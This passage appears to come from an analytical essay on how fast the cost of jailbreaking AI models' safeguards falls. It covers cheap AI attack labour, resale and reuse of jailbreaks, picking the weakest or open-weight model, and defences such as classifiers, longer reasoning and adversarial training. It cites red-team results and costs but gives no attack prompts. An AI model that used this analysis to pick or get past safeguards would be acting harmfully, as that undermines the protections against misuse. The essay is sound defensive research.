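Companies do improve their safeguards, however. If the work needed to defeat a safeguard grows by a factor *h* each year, the margin after *t* years is

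*M* × (*h*/*g*)^*t*

The margin holds only if *h* is at least equal to *g*. If *h* is between 1 and *g*, the margin still shrinks, but more slowly. With *g* = 10, a hundredfold margin lasts 6.6 years if *h* = 5, compared with 2 years if *h* = 1.

A single large improvement raises *M* once but doesn't change *g*, so the margin then shrinks as fast as before. If a company makes its safeguard 40 times harder to break, as in AISI's best-known comparison, it gains ln 40 ÷ ln 10 = 1.6 years at *g* = 10, whenever it makes the improvement. Gaining another 1.6 years requires another 40-fold improvement. A company that releases a model every six months could instead keep pace by making each one about 3.2 times as hard to break as the last.

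OpenAI may have managed that once. In its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 4.8 times as many requests as GPT-6 Astra. If attackers needed 4.8 times as much work as a result, the improvement would offset about eight months of decline at *g* = 10, which is longer than the few months between the two releases. But refusal rates are a poor measure of the work an attack takes, so that work may have grown much less.

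### The falling price of a fixed ability

The best available stand-in for *g* is how fast the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates this rate from the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates over three years. The price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

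The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 4.7-fold a year. In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, scoring 75 per cent on a test of difficult science questions cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

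This pattern is bad for defenders because costs fall fastest just after a model first becomes able to do the work. If the rate of decline slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, a hundredfold margin lasts about 16 months, compared with 22 months at a constant 13-fold a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) reported a lower figure in *The Price of Progress*. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they found that the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best performance for the money. The rate again depended on the level of the score, ranging on the science test from 1.7-fold a year for the lowest band to 31-fold for the highest.

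Sellers of open-weight models face strong competition and can't charge much more than their computing costs, so their prices are a better guide to technical progress. Based on these prices, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives estimates of the yearly price fall of about 1.3-fold from cheaper hardware and 3.22-fold from better algorithms (90 per cent interval 1.54 to 6.75). Multiplied together, the central figures give 4.2-fold a year. Much of the remaining fall in prices probably reflects sellers accepting smaller profits, which they can't do indefinitely.

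| Basis for *g* | *g* per year | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and algorithms only | 4.2 | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5 | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

Although the estimates differ by a factor of three, the lifetime of a hundredfold margin varies by less than a year and a half between them. Even at the slowest rate, that margin would be gone in a little over three years.

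All of these rates are for benchmark questions, and the cost of attack work may change at a different rate. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. One commenter on their article expected the price of open-ended work to fall much more slowly, because it includes retries, checks and a person's approval. An attacker has similar expenses. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the decline.

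The price also falls only for an attacker who keeps using models of the same ability. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the most advanced models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models are larger and reason at greater length. An attacker who needs a model as capable as the target, and upgrades whenever the target does, may therefore pay more each year.

### Capacity and capability grow at other rates

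The price of AI work determines how much of it one attacker can buy. The world's total capacity for such work is also growing, but at a different rate from the fall in price. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

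None of these figures can stand in for *g*. An attacker with $5,000 uses a negligible share of the world's chips, so extra capacity helps only if it lowers the price, which it may not. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, so prices could stop falling or even rise as capacity multiplies.

AI models are also becoming more capable at cybersecurity tasks. AISI measures this by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year.

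As models become able to complete longer tasks, they can do more kinds of jobs, but the attacks they could already do don't get cheaper as a result. The cost of each new job drops in a single step from an expert's wages to the price of computing, and then declines gradually. In the first section's example, a program that did $10,000 of expert work for $1,000 cut the margin from 2.2 to 0.4 at once. The decay formula can't predict such a step, so a forecast based only on falling prices may overestimate how much time a company has.

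### An attack on a network for $168

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models compromised AISI's hardest test network in every completed run, without human help. The network, Zero Energy, simulates a well-protected company, and AISI had not planted a way in. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

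| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

The three models came out within about five months of one another, and they show first the step and then the decline in price. The runs with GPT-5.6 Sol all failed, however much was spent on them. GPT-6 Astra could do the job for $429, and its successor did it for 2.6 times less, but two prices are too few to establish a rate of decline.

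$168 buys less than two hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete an earlier, easier test network, which a model first completed in April 2026. If Zero Energy would take an expert at least that long, the model did the work for less than a tenth of the expert's wages. This comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it should, because a configuration error gave it extra access at the start and nobody was actively defending the network.

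AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the $168 covers only the work that follows once nothing blocks the request, not the cost of a jailbreak. The figure is indirectly relevant to *g* because the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, and someone searching for a new jailbreak has to do similar things. The experiment didn't test whether a model can search for jailbreaks equally well at that price.

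The cheaper a model makes an attack, the more an attacker would pay for a jailbreak. If breaking into a network takes $2,000 of expert labour, a jailbreak that lets a model do it for $168 saves more than $1,800 per network. An attacker who plans to break into 20 such networks could spend $36,000 on the jailbreak and still save money. The margin can therefore shrink even if the safeguard costs as much to break as before, because the attacker has reason to find a larger budget.

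### Labour that can be copied

Skilled human attackers are scarce as well as expensive. To double a team of them, someone has to find more people with the skill, persuade them to join and wait while they learn the job. In a criminal group, each recruit might also talk to the police. When an expert leaves, the team loses much of that person's skill.

An attacker can double a team of AI agents by starting more sessions. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session of a model. Each session starts with the same skill as the first and runs 168 hours a week, about as many hours as four full-time employees work combined.

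Li and Bye estimate that the computing hardware produced over two years could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees if it ran today's most capable models. With a cheaper open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure would be about 8 billion. These figures measure hours rather than finished work, since the quality of agents' work varies, but at this scale an attacker would be limited by budget rather than by the supply of labour.

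GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, $5,000 buys about 460 hours of work, which 30 agents could finish in less than a day. The same money pays an expert at $100 an hour for 50 hours, which is more than a week's work.

Copying changes which attackers the formula describes, but it doesn't change *g*, because it doesn't lower the price of an hour. For someone with no knowledge of jailbreaking, having $5,000 used to be little help, because it was difficult to hire an expert who was both capable and willing. If a program can supply the skill, the margin against that person is the same as against anyone else with $5,000. In that case, AISI's expectation that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack is much less reassuring.

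Extra copies of an agent add less when they all overlook the same things, as agents running the same model tend to do, or when each step of the work depends on the one before.

### Attempts bought from the defender

The full *g* applies only to labour that the attacker can buy from any seller, but each attempt has to run on the model under attack. Roodman and Bye's price falls partly because a buyer can switch to a newer, cheaper model with the same score. An attacker who wants to break Claude Fable 5.2 can't switch, and pays whatever Anthropic charges for it.

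The attacker's bill therefore has a part that shrinks and a part that need not:

cost after *t* years = *A* ÷ *g*^*t* + *C*

Here *A* is the cost of labour once a model can do it, and *C* covers the attempts and the costs the defender adds. Suppose the $10,000 of labour in the first section's example gets ten times cheaper each year (*g* = 10), while the $560 for attempts and $440 for replacement accounts stay the same. The total drops from $11,000 to $2,000 after one year and $1,100 after two, then approaches $1,000. Against an attacker with $5,000, the margin levels off at 0.2. To keep the attack permanently above that attacker's budget, the company would have to raise *C* above $5,000.

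It could try to do so by raising the price of its model, but it would have to charge more than eight times as much per attempt. Its ordinary customers would pay the higher price too, and many would go to a competitor. Refusing the sale is more practical because the company can limit refusals to suspicious accounts. OpenAI refuses more requests from users it considers high risk and has expanded the context that its monitoring systems examine for them. Each account the attacker loses adds to *C* without affecting anyone else.

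Companies can also refuse to sell the attacking labour, but this gives them less control, because attackers can run open-weight models without any company's permission. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that these models trail closed ones in cyber capability by only six to seven months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human input. In the same test, the model failed against Chrome.

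Cheaper labour can also reduce the part of *C* spent on attempts. An attacker who can afford more planning before each attempt may need fewer attempts, as FAR.AI's expert did when choosing which techniques to combine. If better planning cut the number of attempts in the example tenfold, their cost would fall from $560 to $56 at the same price per attempt, and the company would have a tenth as many chances to notice the search.

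## Reused attacks and the weakest available model

An attacker who gets a working jailbreak from somebody else doesn't have to search for one, and pays little more than the price of a query. If development costs *F*, each use costs *m* and attackers use the jailbreak *n* times (*n* here counts uses, not attempts), the average cost per use is

*F*/*n* + *m*

Suppose that *F* is $50,000 and *m* is $1.

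| Uses | Development cost per use | Total cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,001 |
| 1,000 | $50 | $51 |
| 100,000 | $0.50 | $1.50 |

The more often people use the jailbreak, the closer its cost per use comes to *m*, and the less the development cost matters. If automation halves *F*, an attacker who uses the jailbreak once saves $25,000, but at 100,000 uses the cost per use falls only from $1.50 to $1.25. Automated search therefore most helps attackers who would otherwise have to develop a jailbreak alone and use it only a few times.

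A developer who spends $50,000 on a jailbreak can recover the money by selling it to 500 buyers for $100 each. The margin against an attacker with $5,000 is 10 if the attacker has to develop the jailbreak, but about 0.02 if it is for sale. A sale therefore removes the margin immediately, whereas cheaper labour would reduce it over a year or so.

Attackers can also share methods for free. According to The Cognitive Revolution, researchers at Cambridge found that the terrorist group Boko Haram has used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and that it trains members across its cells to jailbreak the models.

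### What limits reuse

A jailbreak stops being useful once the company blocks it, so its developer has a reason to keep it secret. Every buyer might leak it, and every use might reveal it. Suppose each use has the same small chance *d* of leading the company to find and block the attack. The attack then lasts 1/*d* uses on average, and over many such attacks the cost per use is

*F* × *d* + *m*

With the same $50,000 development cost and $1 for each use, attackers pay an average of $1.50 per use if a company catches one use in 100,000, and $51 if it catches one in 1,000. Better detection raises the cost per use 34-fold, even though the attack is no harder to develop.

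That calculation assumes that the attacker starts from scratch after each repair, which is often too optimistic. Timm and colleagues expected jailbreaks copied word for word from public sources to work poorly, because companies patch the exact versions that circulate widely. The underlying mechanism still carried over, so the team adapted published ideas. If adapting a blocked attack costs $500 and the new version also lasts 1,000 uses, each use costs $1.50 again. To make attackers pay the full $50,000 each time, the company has to block the mechanism as well as the wording.

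A company also has to learn of an attack before it can block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. An unreported jailbreak stays open to anyone else who finds it. By contrast, the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* treats the best-known jailbreak of 2026, which led to June's restrictions on Claude Fable 5, as solved by the time the model returned on 1 July.

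Many attacks also fail on other models. FAR.AI found hundreds of combinations that were universal on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of them was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Even on the two weaker models, most jailbreaks from the random search were universal in only one domain, such as chemical weapons. Those the red-teamer chose more often covered three or more. Jailbreaks can also stop being universal when a model is updated. The ten that were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 no longer were on Grok 4.5, though the newer version was no better overall in the other four domains.

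Several models from one company can have the same weakness if they share a classifier. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran an automated attack against the Anthropic classifier that protected three Claude models. A single search produced 135 versions of the attack. On 25 harmful biology requests, the attack got past the classifier 92 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Such an attacker pays *F* once and can use the result on all three models.

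### The cheapest model that suffices

Many attackers don't mind which model helps them. Such an attacker pays the lowest price among the models that can do the job:

cost to the attacker = the smallest *W*ᵢ among models with enough capability

Here *W*ᵢ is the cost of breaking model *i*. At FAR.AI's published prices, an attacker who could use any of the four models it priced would choose Grok 4.5, which costs $58 to break. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than $14,200. If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times as expensive to break, this attacker would still pay $58. If Grok's developer did the same for Grok, breaking it would cost $580, and the attacker would switch to Gemini, which costs $278.

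The lowest price of an attack also tends to fall as more companies reach the same level of capability. If each of five companies has a four in five chance of defending its model well, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. With ten companies, it is 11 per cent.

An attacker first has to find the weak model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes an attacker who tries one model after another until an attack works, the attacker loses interest, or a security team notices. Switching models makes the attacker harder to detect, because each company sees only the attempts on its own model. Public rankings can help attackers find the weak model faster, though they can also put pressure on the lowest-ranked companies.

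The cost of jailbreaking the weakest model matters only for jobs that model can do. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant but didn't directly test whether they were correct, so the $58 buys answers that may not be correct. For some jobs, attackers have little choice of model. GPT-6 Astra could break into AISI's well-protected Zero Energy network, for example, but GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't. Strong safeguards on Astra therefore still limit misuse that requires abilities less defended models lack.

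FAR.AI thinks the weaker companies could close the gap, because every weakness it found belongs to a known type of attack for which defences already exist. It suggests that governments require a minimum standard in public purchasing. The two strongest models took more than a year of work on layered defences, so catching up would probably take time. Even then, models that nobody can defend after release would remain vulnerable.

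### Open-weight models

Most of the safeguards that protect hosted models don't work once a developer publishes a model's weights. AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals, and that whoever runs the model can disable its classifiers. The developer can't patch weaknesses in copies running on other people's computers. AISI's experts broke open-weight models about as quickly as the less protected hosted ones.

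*F* is small, nobody can force attackers to pay it twice, and one person can do the work for everyone by sharing a modified copy. The remaining cost, *m*, is the cost of running the model, which is also low. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

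FAR.AI's researchers made this kind of substitution themselves. Hosted models often refused to rate the harmful test requests, so the researchers used three open-weight models instead. They had drafted the requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data could provide a safeguard that survives a model's release. In December 2025 AISI reported early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can stop a model from learning harmful capabilities while preserving benign ones, but said it was unclear how targeted and effective the technique would be in practice. Undoing the model's refusals would then not be enough, and an attacker would have to train it on the missing knowledge, which takes data and computing. But once one attacker had done this, they could share the result. Filtering also looks harder for cyberattacks than for biological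 weapons, because the knowledge needed to repair software includes much of what an attacker needs. AISI had seen limited progress on defences for open-weight models in general, even in exploratory academic work.

### The adaptation buffer

AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models buy time, even if attackers can switch to an unprotected model. It accepts that nobody can ensure that every model of a given capability is well defended, partly because the cost of developing such a model falls quickly and more organisations can afford it each year. But new capabilities appear first in the most capable models. If those models are well protected, defenders will know about a capability, or expect it, before malicious people can use it in practice. AISI calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", which defenders can use to repair software, prepare institutions and put the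 same capability to beneficial use.

The buffer can last no longer than open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka (2026) gives the newest estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counting the days that open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

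The lag is longer for cyberattacks, where the buffer may matter most. AISI measured it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months, but the two organisations use different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the lag has grown since July.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of task. On short tasks that test one skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. If the result holds, the buffer lasts longest for attacks that require sustained planning.

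An average lag can also hide a large difference in ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can build a complete exploit for a vulnerability it is given. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 32.2 per cent overall in the study, while leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent. AISI also warns that its July figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. If a lag of six to seven months held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI tested in September, an open-weight equivalent would appear in March or April 2027.

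The lag also shows how large a margin is worth having. If an unprotected equivalent appears after *l* years, and a dollar buys *g* times as much attack work each year, a safeguard that starts with a margin of

*g*^*l*

lasts just long enough. At *g* = 10, that is 2.2 for a lag of four months and 3.8 for seven. At Roodman and Bye's rate of 75-fold a year for the newest abilities, it is 4.2 and 12. A hundredfold margin would last two years at *g* = 10, but for most of that time the attacker could do the same work with an open-weight model. A company still needs more than the minimum, because a leaked jailbreak or a sudden advance in automation can remove a small margin within the buffer. Each new frontier model then starts another buffer for whatever it is the first to do.

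Whether a few months are enough depends on how quickly defenders act. Companies can give them a head start by sharing a model before its public release, as Anthropic did when it gave trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos before launching Fable 5. But safeguards on closed models can't prevent attacks that open-weight models can already carry out. The open-weight GLM 5.3, for example, built Firefox exploits from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users.

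Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replies that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, which can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware group can. Who is right depends on how fast the defender can adapt, so the answer may be different for a software company with automated repairs than for a hospital with old equipment.

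### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

Open-weight models compete with jailbroken frontier models on quality as well as price. If a jailbreak damages a frontier model's answers badly enough, an attacker may get better answers from a weaker model that needs no jailbreak.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this damage. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so they took harmless questions in mathematics and biology with known answers and got models to refuse them. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of the same models before the change:

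jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

They counted only questions that the jailbroken model tried to answer. Across eight types of attack, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, normally solved 94 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, so a tax of 91 per cent left it solving about 8 per cent. Attacks that got past refusals equally often could have very different taxes. The tax was no lower for larger models, and it didn't consistently rise with harder problems.

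Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reach a different conclusion about the effect of capability. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of their models, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent when it reasoned at maximum length. Much of the difference came from attacks that disguise the question, because the weaker models often failed to decipher it.

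The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Nikolić and colleagues compared models of different sizes from one older family, all of which may have been too weak to show the effect. Their attacks with the highest tax had another model rewrite the request, whereas Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. An attacker without an answer key couldn't pick the best result as well, although practice on harmless questions would help.

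The newer study is the better guide to frontier models, but it covers only Claude models and harmless questions, and most of its jailbreaks can't get past current classifiers. An attacker cares about the tax on the attacks that do. Opus 4.6 lost only 2 per cent of its accuracy under the automated attack that evaded Anthropic's classifier, which fits AISI's experience with its own jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a company's case for the safety of its model shouldn't rely on the tax.

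Timm and colleagues agree, but their claim that the tax disappears as models become more capable goes further than the evidence. Across all the models Zhu and colleagues tested, the loss was 21.8 per cent on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12 per cent on those that required the least. In a preliminary test on a longer, agentic task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 per cent.

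Small losses can compound over a long task. If ten steps must all succeed and a jailbreak lowers the chance of success at each by 7.7 per cent, the chance of finishing falls to 45 per cent of what it was (0.923¹⁰). A loss of 33.1 per cent per step would reduce it to 2 per cent, and a loss of 2 per cent per step to 82 per cent. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes would lose less.

On four of the five sets of questions, Opus 4.6 under an average jailbreak scored within a few points of Opus 4.5 without one. Opus 4.5 was about three months older, so the jailbreak set the attacker back by roughly three months. The setback may be somewhat larger, because Opus 4.6 was also reasoning at greater length. Open-weight models trail by four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests. If the two measures are comparable, an attacker with an average jailbreak gains at most one to four months of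 progress over a free open-weight model with no safeguards, and may not find that worth the cost of breaking a well-defended model.

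## Raising the cost of attack with the defender's own compute

An attacker will prefer a free open-weight model only while the well-defended one stays expensive to break, but the attacker's labour keeps getting cheaper. Cryptography solves this problem with longer keys, because each bit the defender adds doubles the number of keys an attacker must search. If the price of searching falls tenfold a year, the defender must add about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) a year to keep the same margin.

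Over 30 years that comes to about 100 bits. Even if the work of encrypting grew in proportion to key length, going from 128 bits to 228 would less than double it, while the work of guessing the key would rise by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The defender can add all the bits on the first day, and people who hold the right key never notice. A longer key protects only against guessing, since a mistake in the software can let an attacker in however long the key is.

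For a model's safeguards, the question is how much more an attack costs when the defender spends more. Suppose that the computing an attack requires, *W*, depends on the computing that the company puts into defence, *D*, as

*W* ∝ *D*^*e*

If *e* is 1, doubling the defence doubles the attacker's work. Cheaper computing helps both sides, so a company with a constant budget can buy *g* times as much defence each year as the year before, and the attacker's work grows by *h* = *g*^*e*. The company can then keep its margin without a larger budget only if *e* is at least 1. With *e* = 0.5 and *g* = 10, it would have to multiply its budget by ten every year. A cryptographic key does better than a defence with any fixed *e*, because the attacker's work grows exponentially with the key's length.

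### Classifiers

Anthropic built its 2025 Constitutional Classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of rules for which content is allowed and which is forbidden. A model without refusal training generated examples of both kinds. Anthropic then had the examples translated, reworded and put into the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's text, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

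Anthropic found that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. That increase, about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

An attacker who drew at random from those attempts would need about 23 tries per success instead of 1.2. A quarter more compute therefore multiplied the tries needed by about 20, which is equivalent to adding 4.3 bits to a key or offsetting 1.3 years of decline in the cost of attack at *g* = 10. The company can't repeat this gain by adding a second copy of the same classifiers, because the copy would miss the same attempts. The attempts were also fixed attacks, and an attacker who learns which 4.4 per cent work will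 use those instead of drawing at random.

Further red-teaming showed that attackers could sometimes split or disguise harmful material so that neither the question nor the answer looked harmful on its own. In January 2026 Anthropic reported on a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which judges the answer together with the question. The first version had raised running costs by 50%, so the company also looked for savings.

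Anthropic first put a small classifier in front of a larger one, so that the larger one had to examine only about 10 per cent of traffic. This change, newer models and more efficient software together cut the computing more than fivefold. Anthropic then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on signals that the main model produces anyway, and cut the computing about eightfold again. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Anthropic calculates that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5 per cent to a separate classifier. The system then averages the two scores.

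| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The compute needed to run the classifiers fell by a factor of nearly 30, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the newest system had the same rate of serious jailbreaks as the oldest, testers would expect 3.7 in 198,000 queries and would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using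 substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers added about 24 per cent to the compute needed to run the main model. The newest system adds less than 1 per cent, so Anthropic could run much more classification than it does now. In its 2025 experiments, larger classifiers and classifiers trained on more data caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of wrongful refusals, which suggests that more classification would help. But the experiments measured the share of a fixed set of jailbreaks that the classifiers caught, not how much more an adaptive attacker would have to spend.

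### Longer reasoning

A company can make a reasoning model reason longer before answering, without retraining it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether this makes two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. The attack worked less often as the model reasoned longer, and on many such tasks its success rate approached zero.

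When the request was for harmful help, the benefit of longer reasoning depended on the attacker. Longer reasoning steadily improved resistance to a set of 35 known jailbreaks, but it did little against an attacking model that revised its request after each failure. That model succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules. Longer reasoning can't settle what an unclear rule forbids, though it helps a model apply a clear one. The attacking model usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which left a question with legitimate uses and an answer that might not break any rule.

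Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Going from the lowest level to the highest therefore about doubled the number of attempts, equivalent to adding about one bit to a cryptographic key. Each average is based on only 20 successful attacks.

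*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, varying the length of their reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35 per cent of the instructions planted in its reading material to about 75 per cent. Refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70 per cent at every length. These requests didn't use jailbreaks, so the test doesn't show whether longer reasoning would help against them, but it gives no evidence that this defence works against misuse.

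Longer reasoning can even help the attacker. When Wu and colleagues counted harmful material in the reasoning itself, the models did worse the longer they reasoned, because every extra token was another chance to write something harmful. A company can avoid most of this risk by hiding the reasoning from users. Zaremba and colleagues found a problem that hiding the reasoning doesn't solve. At most settings, attacks succeeded more often when the model reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

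*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a partial explanation for such mixed results. It finds that extra reasoning helps more when a model is already robust, and that training the model on attacks increases this benefit. If so, a company can't substitute reasoning for safety training. It also has to pay for the extra reasoning on every ordinary request, unless it can tell which requests need it.

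### Searching before the attacker does

A company can also use its compute to attack its own model, and it has three advantages over an outsider. It can start before release, when nobody else has access. It can see the model's internal signals and the classifiers' scores, so it learns more from each failure. And it can train on any jailbreak it finds, which can protect the model against everyone who might have used it.

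In the best case, these advantages would give the defender an exchange rate like that of a key. Suppose that a model has 1,000 weaknesses, and that a search finds each one after an average of 1,000 GPU-hours. An attacker will find the first in about an hour. If the company searches for *D* hours beforehand and repairs everything it finds, the number of weaknesses left is

1,000 × *e*^(−*D*/1,000)

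Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the exponent above. After the defender has searched for 5,000 hours, about seven weaknesses remain, and the attacker needs about 150 hours to find one. Every further 693 hours of searching by the defender doubles the attacker's work, just as adding one bit to an encryption key doubles the work of guessing it.

This happens only if all weaknesses are equally easy to find, every repair is complete, and the attacker searches in the same places as the company. The company also loses some of its progress whenever a new model brings new weaknesses, and leading companies release several models a year.

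*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2024) comes closest to measuring how much more compute an attacker needs when the defender uses more. The researchers trained language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to classify text, for example as spam, then repeatedly attacked them and trained them on the attacks. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent.

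The results show the value of using compute once to protect against all attackers. Before this training, an attack on a single message succeeded half the time if it used a millionth of the compute used for the model's original training. The defender then used as much compute as ten such attacks would use, and the success rate fell below 10 per cent.

On the spam task, Howe and colleagues measured how much computing an attacker needed for a 2 per cent success rate after different amounts of defensive training. At every model size, doubling the training less than doubled the computing the attacker needed, so the exchange rate *e* was still below 1. Larger models were in a better position, and if that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computing than defending it. This extrapolates from classifiers much smaller than a frontier model, and nobody has shown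 that it holds for jailbreaks.

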